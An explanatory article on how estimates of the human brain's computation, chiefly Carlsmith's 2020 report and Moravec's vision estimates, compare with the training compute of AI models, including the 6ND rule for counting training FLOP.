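# Comparing the computation of brains with the training compute of AI models

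## What is counted on each side of the comparison?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the operations a brain performs with the training compute of an AI model. The brain's operations are estimated either per second or over the years in which a person learns. Training compute is all the computation a developer uses to produce the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer.

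The human brain is the only known system with general human ability, so the amount of computation it does looks like evidence of how much suffices for that ability. In early forecasts, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when available computers would match the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the brain's side of this comparison for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than 30 experts and still described his figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

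### Spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its branches, the dendrites, pick up signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often sum up the expected size of this push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with past activity on both sides of the synapse, which is part of how a brain learns.

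An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found put the number of synapses between 1e14 (1 followed by 14 zeros) and 1e15.

The event to count is a synaptic operation, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The number of synapses multiplied by the average number of spikes each receives per second gives synaptic operations per second. A synapse that receives no spike adds nothing to this figure, and neither do the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue and affect whole groups of neurons. Carlsmith includes learning and these other signals as separate items in his compute budget.

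To convert synaptic operations into FLOP, an estimator has to choose how many FLOP to count for each operation. The simplest choice is one, for adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This is a modelling choice, since neurons are not known to perform floating-point arithmetic, and Carlsmith's estimates do not depend on their doing so.

### Parameters and passes

An artificial neural network consists of units in layers. Each connection between two units has an adjustable number, called a parameter or weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. A dense network performs the multiplication for every connection each time it processes an input.

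A hypothetical network that sorts fruit takes in five measurements (say, weight, length, width, redness and firmness), passes them through two layers of ten units each, and outputs five scores, one for each kind of fruit. It has (5 × 10) + (10 × 10) + (10 × 5) = 200 connections, and each connection is one parameter. Real networks also have some extra constants, few enough to ignore here.

A forward pass is one run of the network from measurements to scores. Each of the 200 weights is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes 400 FLOP. Running a trained network this way is called inference.

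Training sets the weights. The computer takes a fruit whose kind is already known, does a forward pass, and measures the error in the scores. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, usually after pooling the results from a batch of examples. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is normally to predict the next one.

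### Why training costs six FLOP per parameter

The backward pass takes more computation than the forward pass because it needs two results for every weight. The first is the weight's effect on the error. The computer multiplies the error signal at the unit above by the number that came through the connection on the forward pass, and adds the product to a running total for the batch. The second is the effect of the unit below on the error. The computer multiplies the same error signal by the weight and adds the product to a sum for the lower unit, which becomes the error signal for the next step back. Each result takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight, on top of 2 for the forward pass.

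How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the same figure with matrices. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs A by a matrix of weights W to give C = AW, and let L be the error. The forward pass is that one multiplication, and the backward pass is two more of equal size:

∂L/∂W = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C) and ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Wᵀ

Each of the three costs 2 FLOP per weight per example, hence the rule

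C ≈ 6ND

where C now stands for training compute, N for the number of parameters and D for the number of examples or tokens that the computer processes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used it for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It remains the standard shortcut: Farhadi and Pratt (2026) teach it in a lecture course, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to models of molecules.

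For the fruit network, the rule gives 1,200 FLOP per example, which is slightly too high. The first layer has no layer below it, so the computer can skip the second result for its 50 weights, saving 100 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in machine learning, did a similar count for a small network and found a backward-to-forward ratio of 1:1 in the first layer and 2:1 in all the others. Adjusting the weights takes about 2 FLOP per weight with the simplest method, but happens only once per batch, so with batches of 100 fruit it adds 4 FLOP per fruit. Epoch AI then checked the ratio with a profiler, a program that counts operations as they run. Overall ratios ranged from 1:1 to 3:1, with the highest from a contrived network with a single input. The ratio should be near 2:1 for deep networks with large batches, though the check is rough and the profiler miscounted some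 operations.

The rule is less reliable when a network's parameter count does not reflect how much computation it does. Transformers have a step called attention, which compares tokens with one another and takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, leaves attention out because it typically took less than 10% of the total computation. That does not hold for long texts. According to the textbook, a model that represents each token with about 8,000 numbers uses as much computation on attention as on everything else once its training texts reach roughly 64,000 tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, the rule overestimates computation if N counts every parameter, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks. N has to count only the parameters that are active for a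 given token.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, are the most important exception for vision. They apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture, so each parameter is used in many multiplications per image. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) put a training step for one sample at 1,111 FLOP per parameter in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, where the simple rule would give 6. Even a translation model came to 149, because each sample is a whole sequence of words and the weights are used again on each word. A better rule for such cases, from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, is about two FLOP per connection for a forward pass, even when many connections share a parameter. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of six for language models but measures compute with a profiler for models that handle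 images and text together.

Weight sharing also weakens the popular analogy between parameters and synapses. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, whereas a synapse stays in one place, so the network's connections are a synapse's closer counterpart. Comparing parameters with synapses makes the network look far smaller than its amount of arithmetic would suggest.

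### Rate, total, storage and data

These comparisons involve four different quantities, and confusing them can cause errors of many factors of ten. Suppose the fruit network is trained for ten seconds on 1,000 fruit, each shown ten times.

| Quantity | In a brain | In an artificial network | In the fruit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Synaptic operations per second | FLOP per second (FLOP/s) | 1.2e6 FLOP/s |
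| Total | Operations over a lifetime of learning | FLOP over a training run | 1.2e7 FLOP |
| Storage | Synapses | Parameters | 200 parameters |
| Data | Experience | Examples or tokens | 1,000 fruit, ten showings each |

The total is 6 × 200 × 10,000 = 1.2e7 FLOP, because D counts every showing, including repeats. The total can also be calculated from the hardware. If the chip can do at most 4e6 FLOP/s and uses 30% of that capacity for the training arithmetic, ten seconds of training also comes to 1.2e7 FLOP. Epoch AI recommends this second method when a developer reports chips and training time but few details of the design, and suggests 30% as a default for large language models. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, combines the two methods in one equation, in which the hardware's actual throughput multiplied by the training time equals 6ND.

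Now suppose the same 200 connections were synapses, a new fruit appeared every second, and each synapse received one spike per fruit. That would be 200 synaptic operations per second, or 2e6 operations over 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours). Forecasters calculate a brain's "lifetime compute" the same way, multiplying the whole brain's rate by the number of seconds it has spent learning.

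If each synaptic operation counts as one FLOP, the biological version of a network comes to one-sixth as much computation as an artificial version with the same wiring. This difference comes entirely from the method of counting, so we can't infer anything from it about the efficiency of nerve tissue. The artificial count includes a multiplication, an addition and 4 FLOP for learning, while the biological count includes only one addition.

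Rates and totals are easy to confuse because "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" can mean either. For example, the European Commission's guidelines on the European Union's AI Act use a threshold of training compute to help identify general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives this threshold as a total of 1e23 floating-point operations, but WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary for clients, describes it as the cumulative number of operations "per second". The petaflop-day, a unit in many AI papers, also sounds like a rate but is a total. It is the number of operations a machine performs in one day at 1e15 FLOP/s, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

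A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the Commission's worked examples. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5e22 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The other has 1 billion parameters, about a quarter as many, but its training took 370,000 hours of work on fast chips and used 6.5e23 FLOP, almost nine times as much compute.

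A high rate of computation does not make up for a lack of storage. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimates assume that memory and the speed of moving data are never the bottleneck, so a computer with the estimated FLOP/s might still be unable to match the brain.

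Data is the hardest of the four to put in a common unit. A model's training tokens are easy to count, but there is no agreed number of examples in a second of a person looking at a street.

### Enough and required

An amount of compute is enough if at least one program that uses no more than that amount could do what the brain does, and it is required if no program using less could.

Evidence from brains bears mostly on how much computation is enough, rather than on the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge is known. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a crossing, but a better engineer might need far fewer, and the planner can't tell how few from the old bridge. If the old bridge is steel, the planner must also work out how many bricks could do the job of that much steel, and there is no clear answer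 to which number is "equivalent". A brain is closer to the steel bridge. It uses the methods that evolution happened to find in living cells, and a computer may have methods that need less computation.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, thought this might understate what we can learn from the brain. He expected the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. For those tasks, the brain's computing capacity would also be near the minimum needed. Carlsmith reports the idea without investigating it.

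Whether a compute budget is enough also depends on its purpose. A budget can be enough to run an existing program but far too small to find that program by training. For example, Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. An estimate of the brain's operations per second is primarily an estimate of the compute needed to run a comparable program. To draw conclusions about training, a forecaster has to add a claim about how much learning it takes to arrive at such a program.

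## How many operations per second does the human brain perform?

Carlsmith's main estimate is that between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. The estimates he collected from other people range from about 1e12 to 1e43 operations per second. Those below about 1e17 differ mostly in the assumed number of synapses and firing rate. The higher ones come from people who think a program would have to reproduce the brain in much finer detail.

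Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the same work, puts the most weight on the mechanistic estimate, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts. The approach starts from the idea that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signalling could therefore leave out the rest of its chemistry. That gives four costs to add up:

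Total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signals

### Synapses and firing rates

The usual range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses appears in a standard neuroscience textbook by Kandel and colleagues, along with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, suggests a narrower range of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14. The number is uncertain because synapses are hard to count. They are 200 to 500 nanometres wide, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and they start to decay shortly after death.

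The firing rate has been harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates treated a rate like that as the average. Nick Bostrom used 100 in 1998, and Ray Kurzweil used 200 in 1999. Recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even those may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. Shoham and colleagues (2005) cite an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent", meaning that they fire too rarely to show up in most recordings.

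The brain's energy supply provides a separate limit on how often neurons can fire. Every spike lets ions across the cell membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. Lennie (2003) calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he deliberately chose values that understate the energy used by each spike, he still got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. If he is even roughly right, neurons in the cortex cannot average 100 spikes per second.

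Carlsmith gives most weight to this energy evidence and uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, although the experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives

1e14 synapses × 0.1 = 1e13 synaptic operations per second

1e15 synapses × 1 = 1e15 synaptic operations per second

### FLOP per synaptic operation

The low-end estimate is one FLOP per synaptic operation, because the simplest model needs only a single addition. It needs no multiplication, since a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition also doesn't have to be very precise. Koch (1999) put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits, and Bartol and colleagues (2015) found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, compared with the 32 bits of a standard FLOP.

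Representing a synapse's response to a spike as one addition leaves out the randomness in whether the synapse releases its chemical signal. A spike has less than a 10% chance of triggering release at some synapses and more than a 90% chance at others. Paul Christiano thought a program could imitate this with little compute by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

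The effect of a spike also takes time to build up and fade, as channels in the receiving cell open and close. Sarpeshkar (2010) counted 40 FLOP for this response, which he assumed lasts 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's high-end estimate is 100 FLOP, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves room for things he might have missed. Synaptic transmission then takes between 1e13 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s and 1e15 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

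These figures depend heavily on counting operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses would need 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, so even the simplest model would need at least as many operations per second as the upper end of Carlsmith's range.

### The decision to fire

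A simulation of the brain also has to compute whether each neuron fires, given the inputs it has received. This may take roughly as much computation as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. There are at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, but the average synapse receives at most about one spike per second, while a simulation may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more because a neuron could fire at any moment.

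Carlsmith compares several models of the firing decision, rounding the number of neurons up to 1e11:

| Model of the neuron | What it represents | FLOP per time step | Time step | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | A sum of inputs, set to zero if negative | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich model | Two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | about 1e15 FLOP/s |
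| Hodgkin-Huxley model | Ion currents through the membrane, with the cell treated as a single compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1e17 FLOP/s |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | An imitation of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron | 1e7 | 1 ms | about 1e21 FLOP/s |

For the Hodgkin-Huxley model, for example, 120 FLOP × 10,000 steps per second × 1e11 neurons is 1.2e17 FLOP/s. The FLOP counts for this model and the Izhikevich model come from a 2004 paper by Izhikevich, and Carlsmith did not verify them. They would be lower if a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then compute all its spikes at once, as Christiano suggested.

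Fairly simple models have had some success at predicting when real neurons fire. A review by Naud and Gerstner (2012) reports that models that need less computation than Hodgkin-Huxley predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But the cells were in a dish, and the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. It is also unclear how accurate a model's predictions have to be to be good enough, because we don't know what function the spikes serve in most neurons.

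Modeling a whole circuit whose job is known would be more convincing. One candidate is a group of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythm for the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce the rhythm well. Very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce almost the same rhythm, so a program that only had to produce this rhythm could leave out a lot of biological detail. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also ensures smooth transitions between different modes of operation, which most models can't capture.

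The roundworm *C. elegans* is a more discouraging case. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith does not think a shortage of FLOP/s was the main obstacle, so the failure is only weak evidence for the higher estimates in the table. But it does mean that no simulation has confirmed any of the estimates by reproducing the full range of an animal's behavior, even a worm's.

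Carlsmith treats the Izhikevich model as a decent default and the Hodgkin-Huxley model as probably more than is necessary. His range for firing decisions is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same as for synaptic transmission.

### Dendrites and the deep network

Channels in the membranes of dendrites can produce local spikes, and inputs that arrive close together in time and place can have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Moore and colleagues (2017) measured dendrites in living brains and found that they spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. Models that use less compute leave out this activity and treat dendrites as wires that carry inputs to the cell body.

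Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why this might not cost much to model. Dendrites branch like a tree, so the number of places where inputs can interact can't exceed the number of inputs. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and count 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear step (a step whose output is not simply proportional to its input). Without dendrites, the neuron costs

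1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

With ten dendritic branches that each process 100 inputs before passing the result to the cell body, it costs

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Even if every input had a branch of its own, the cost would rise only about elevenfold.

Several experts found this kind of argument plausible, though the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not. The argument also does not fit well with the rest of the estimate, because Amodei's example counts operations for every input at every time step, whereas the estimate for synapses counts them only when a spike arrives. If a program skipped silent synapses but still had to update every branch each millisecond, having 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could make the total 100 or 1,000 times larger.

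Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence for very high estimates of the brain's computation. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the neuron's output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer to do this well. That network predicted the spikes very accurately and explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body.

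Carlsmith worked out the cost from the network's dimensions. The first layer applies filters 35 time steps wide to 1,278 synaptic inputs, and the other six apply them to the 128 channels of the layer below:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-and-add pairs

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-and-add pairs

This is roughly 10 million pairs, or 2e7 FLOP, per millisecond of one neuron's activity. That is 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, which is rounded to 1e21 in the table.

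The researchers also found why imitating the neuron took such a large network. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors, whose channels stay open for an unusually long time, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Because this identifies a mechanism that makes the neuron hard to imitate, the result is more interesting than a mere failure to find a small network.

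It still doesn't show that a brain needs 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron. The network imitates a simulation with random inputs, and nobody knows how closely that simulation matches a living cell or whether the brain uses the behaviour that was so hard to predict. The network also had to predict the voltage and the timing of single spikes, but in many parts of the brain only the firing rate may matter. Beniaguev and colleagues call their network's size an upper bound. They expected that smaller networks could do the job and released their data so that others could look for them.

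Predicting a system is also different from matching what it can do. For example, predicting a hurricane might take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. To get around this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real layer 5 neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons are powerful computers, but Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

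The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitates. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that scaling the original simulation up to a whole brain would take 1e24 FLOP/s, so the 1e21 figure already reflects one large simplification, and more may be possible. He thinks dendrites are probably the biggest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require, but he doesn't treat this single result, which was unpublished when he wrote, as strong evidence.

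### Learning and other signals

Learning changes both synapses and neurons, so a program that could learn as people do would need additional compute to model those changes. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic operation. The simplest models of learning, Hebbian rules, strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Experts who favoured a comparison with the training of artificial networks suggested that learning would double the compute needed for a network with fixed weights. By the usual count of four FLOP for the backward pass and two for the forward pass, it would triple. A model by Benna and Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. This might multiply the compute by a factor of 2 to 30.

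Some of the changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. A program could use a great deal of computation on each such event without noticeably raising its FLOP/s. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses, which could make learning require more computation because there are far more channels than synapses. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith lists learning among the largest uncertainties in the overall estimate.

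He adds nothing for the brain's other signals because he considers them slower, less precisely targeted, rarer or less clearly important than spikes. Neuropeptides, for instance, are signalling molecules that spread through the tissue to whole populations of neurons, and it may take around 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each needed as much computation as a neuron. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

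The case for leaving out electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to another, is weaker. A simulation might have to update them every millisecond, about a thousand times as often as a chemical synapse receives a spike. They would then have to be a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to add little computation. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor, and he acknowledges that this could reflect the limits of their instruments.

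Each of the three main components of the estimate has a high end of 1e17 FLOP/s. These high ends add up to 3e17, but Carlsmith keeps 1e17 as the overall high end because the ends of the range are too arbitrary for a factor of three to mean much. He describes them as "neither principled nor fully independent".

### Could the whole method be wrong?

We can test the mechanistic method on a machine whose computing power is known. The V100, a chip often used for AI at the time, has about 2e10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

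Counting synapses could be a similar mistake. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons can be described with only about ten variables. If the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity, a computer with reliable parts could store that quantity once. Carlsmith says he would put this possibility at the top of his list for further research.

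The method could also give too low a number. Owls can detect differences of less than ten microseconds in the timing of sounds, and if such precision mattered throughout the brain, millisecond steps would be far too coarse. The average firing rate might also be nearer 10 spikes per second than 1. Overall, Carlsmith finds the arguments for smaller budgets stronger than those for larger ones. He also considers functional estimates from vision weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

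### Limits from physics and communication

The limit method sets a ceiling on the brain's computation without asking how neurons work. It relies on Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit means that two different starting states end up as the same state. This reduces the number of states the computer could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a compensating increase in disorder somewhere else, normally as heat in the surroundings. The minimum energy is

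E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The brain sheds its heat into blood and skull at about 310 kelvin (37°C), so

E = 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules per bit

The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. At 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, it can erase at most

20 ÷ 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits per second

Perhaps 25% to 40% of that energy goes to housekeeping tasks such as making proteins, but correcting for this would hardly change the result.

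An ordinary FLOP combines two numbers into one, so it erases at least as many bits as one of the numbers contains, unless the computer keeps a copy of an input. With 8-bit numbers, the limit on erased bits therefore allows at most about 9e20 FLOP/s. The most efficient of the usual digital multiplication circuits erase 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. At that rate, the maximum is about 1e19 FLOP/s.

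The weak point of the upper bound from Landauer's principle is its assumption that the brain's operations resemble ordinary FLOP. The principle limits bit erasures, and in theory a computer can do almost any amount of computation with very few erasures by using reversible operations, which preserve enough information to recover their inputs. The bound therefore holds only if a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average and one FLOP is enough to match it.

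The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both seemed to find this plausible. Riedel pointed out that perception discards huge amounts of information. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to turn them into a decision to dodge a flying rock to the left or right. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought some of the brain's computation might be close to reversible.

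Carlsmith is more persuaded by how much energy the brain's machinery uses. A spike in the cortex consumes about 2.4e9 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and each one releases about 25 kT. That is 6e10 kT, tens of billions of times the Landauer minimum for a single bit. Computing with less energy than that minimum would require extraordinarily delicate hardware, and nothing about a spike suggests that the brain works this way. This argument makes it unlikely that the brain needs more operations per second than the ceiling, though it depends little on the Landauer minimum itself.

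The communication method estimates the brain's FLOP/s from how much information moves around it. AI Impacts measured this in traversed edges per second, which is how quickly a computer can follow links in a large network, and estimated the brain's rate at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14. In the few computers they compared, this rate rose roughly in proportion to FLOP/s. If the same ratio held for brains, the brain's rate would correspond to about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. There is little reason to expect this, since engineers choose how to divide a computer's resources between communication and arithmetic. Carlsmith did not vet the figures and included the method mostly to encourage further work.

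### Why some estimates are much higher

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain, which means copying its workings in software, at different levels of detail. A model that represents groups of neurons would need 1e15 FLOP/s, one with individual spiking neurons 1e18, one that includes the cell's metabolism 1e25, and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules 1e43. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, whose attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists, the consensus was that the right level lay between spiking neurons and metabolism.

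Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, even though both describe cells that exchange spikes. The main difference is that Sandberg and Bostrom update everything at each time step. Carlsmith also notes that their figure may be a mistake, because the method they use elsewhere would suggest 1e15 components × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second, which is 1e19 rather than 1e18. For emulations more detailed than spiking neurons, the disagreement is about how much biology the copy must include.

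Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, estimated about 1e21 FLOP/s and used the figure to argue that machines were unlikely to overtake human intelligence this century. He objected that Kurzweil's estimate, which multiplied neurons, synapses and firing rates much as the simple mechanistic estimates do, left out most of the processing. He argued that dendrites transform signals on their way to the cell body, and that proteins process information even in neurons that don't fire. He regarded his own total as a lower bound because it omitted most of the chemistry inside the neuron.

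Some of his inputs look doubtful. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses (1e13), which is well below the usual range and inconsistent with his other figures. He puts three-quarters of all neurons in the cerebellum and gives them an average of 25,000 synapses each, which implies about 1.6e15 synapses in the cerebellum alone. He repeats an average firing rate of 200 spikes per second, which Lennie's energy budget rules out. He also assigns almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, which by Carlsmith's figures makes up about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. Most of the cerebellum's neurons are small granule cells with comparatively few synapses.

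Carlsmith and Dettmers differ mainly in their assumptions about dendrites. Carlsmith thinks a program could summarise what dendrites do with a few extra steps per neuron, or perhaps leave it out. Dettmers thinks dendrites raise the brain's computation by several orders of magnitude. His total agrees with the figure from Beniaguev and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation, because both estimates are far too high if the detailed behaviour of dendrites isn't necessary for what the brain does.

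### The overall conclusion

Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match what the human brain can do, given the right software, which he warns could be very difficult to create. He gives a probability of less than 10% that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He trained in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures than their field as a whole.

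The first of these statements allows for a nearly 50% chance that 1e15 FLOP/s is too little, so it is weaker than people sometimes make it sound.

In 2020, when Carlsmith wrote, a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and could perform about 1e14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could perform about 1e15 FLOP/s for around $100,000. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4e17 FLOP/s, above the top of his mechanistic range. If his best guess was right, computers already had enough raw speed, and only a program that could use it was missing.

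## How many synaptic operations does human vision use?

Vision is the usual test case for comparing brains with machines because neuroscientists have mapped the visual parts of the brain better than most others, and computers can already do some of what those parts do.

Light entering the eye falls on the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue that counts as part of the brain. The retina sends signals along the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres, towards the visual cortex at the back of the head. Many neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex, respond to lines and edges at particular angles. V1 passes signals on to areas V2 to V5. Researchers have traditionally linked V4 with colours and curves.

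Artificial networks that learn to label photographs develop units that respond to features similar to those that neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Carlsmith reports that a model built on one such network accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in a monkey's V1, more than any earlier model.

### Moravec's estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early estimate of the computation in human vision. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, multiplied three numbers:

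1,000,000 fibres × 1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 1e10 operations per second

Moravec treated each fibre of the optic nerve as one point in an image. In the retina, a thin layer of neurons performs one simple operation, such as detecting an edge, and the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as that layer. He assumed that the cortex computes as densely as the retina, so he gave it a thousand operations for every point. This number is the weakest of the three because he inferred it from the thickness of the tissue instead of counting operations.

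Each of these operations takes a computer many instructions. Moravec used a PDP-10, a large research computer of the time, which carried out about one instruction per microsecond. It needed at least ten seconds for one simple operation, subtracting the local average from every pixel of a 256 × 256 picture. That is about 150 instructions per pixel, so 1e10 operations per second would take about 1.5e12 instructions per second. The PDP-10 was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this factor to about 100,000, because a program wouldn't have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) gives a range of a hundred thousand to a million for the same factor.

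Moravec concluded that slow machines were a major reason for AI's disappointing progress. A reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), disputed his forecast more than his count. It argued that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

His later estimate relies on the retina alone. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, noted that robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina's million output fibres each report such a detection about ten times a second, which gives

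100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second

He then multiplied by 100,000, his figure for how much larger the brain is than the retina, to get 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. If vision takes up a tenth of the brain, its share is 1e13, about seven times what the 1976 method gives before his reduction.

Moravec's estimate assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He didn't claim that it would be enough to simulate individual neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and a neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second.

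Both of Moravec's estimates also depend on the choice of ten images per second. People can't tell separate images apart at faster rates, but they can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 instead would make both estimates five times higher.

### How many synapses serve vision?

Counting synapses doesn't require knowing what the visual system computes, but published counts for vision differ by a factor of 20 to 30.

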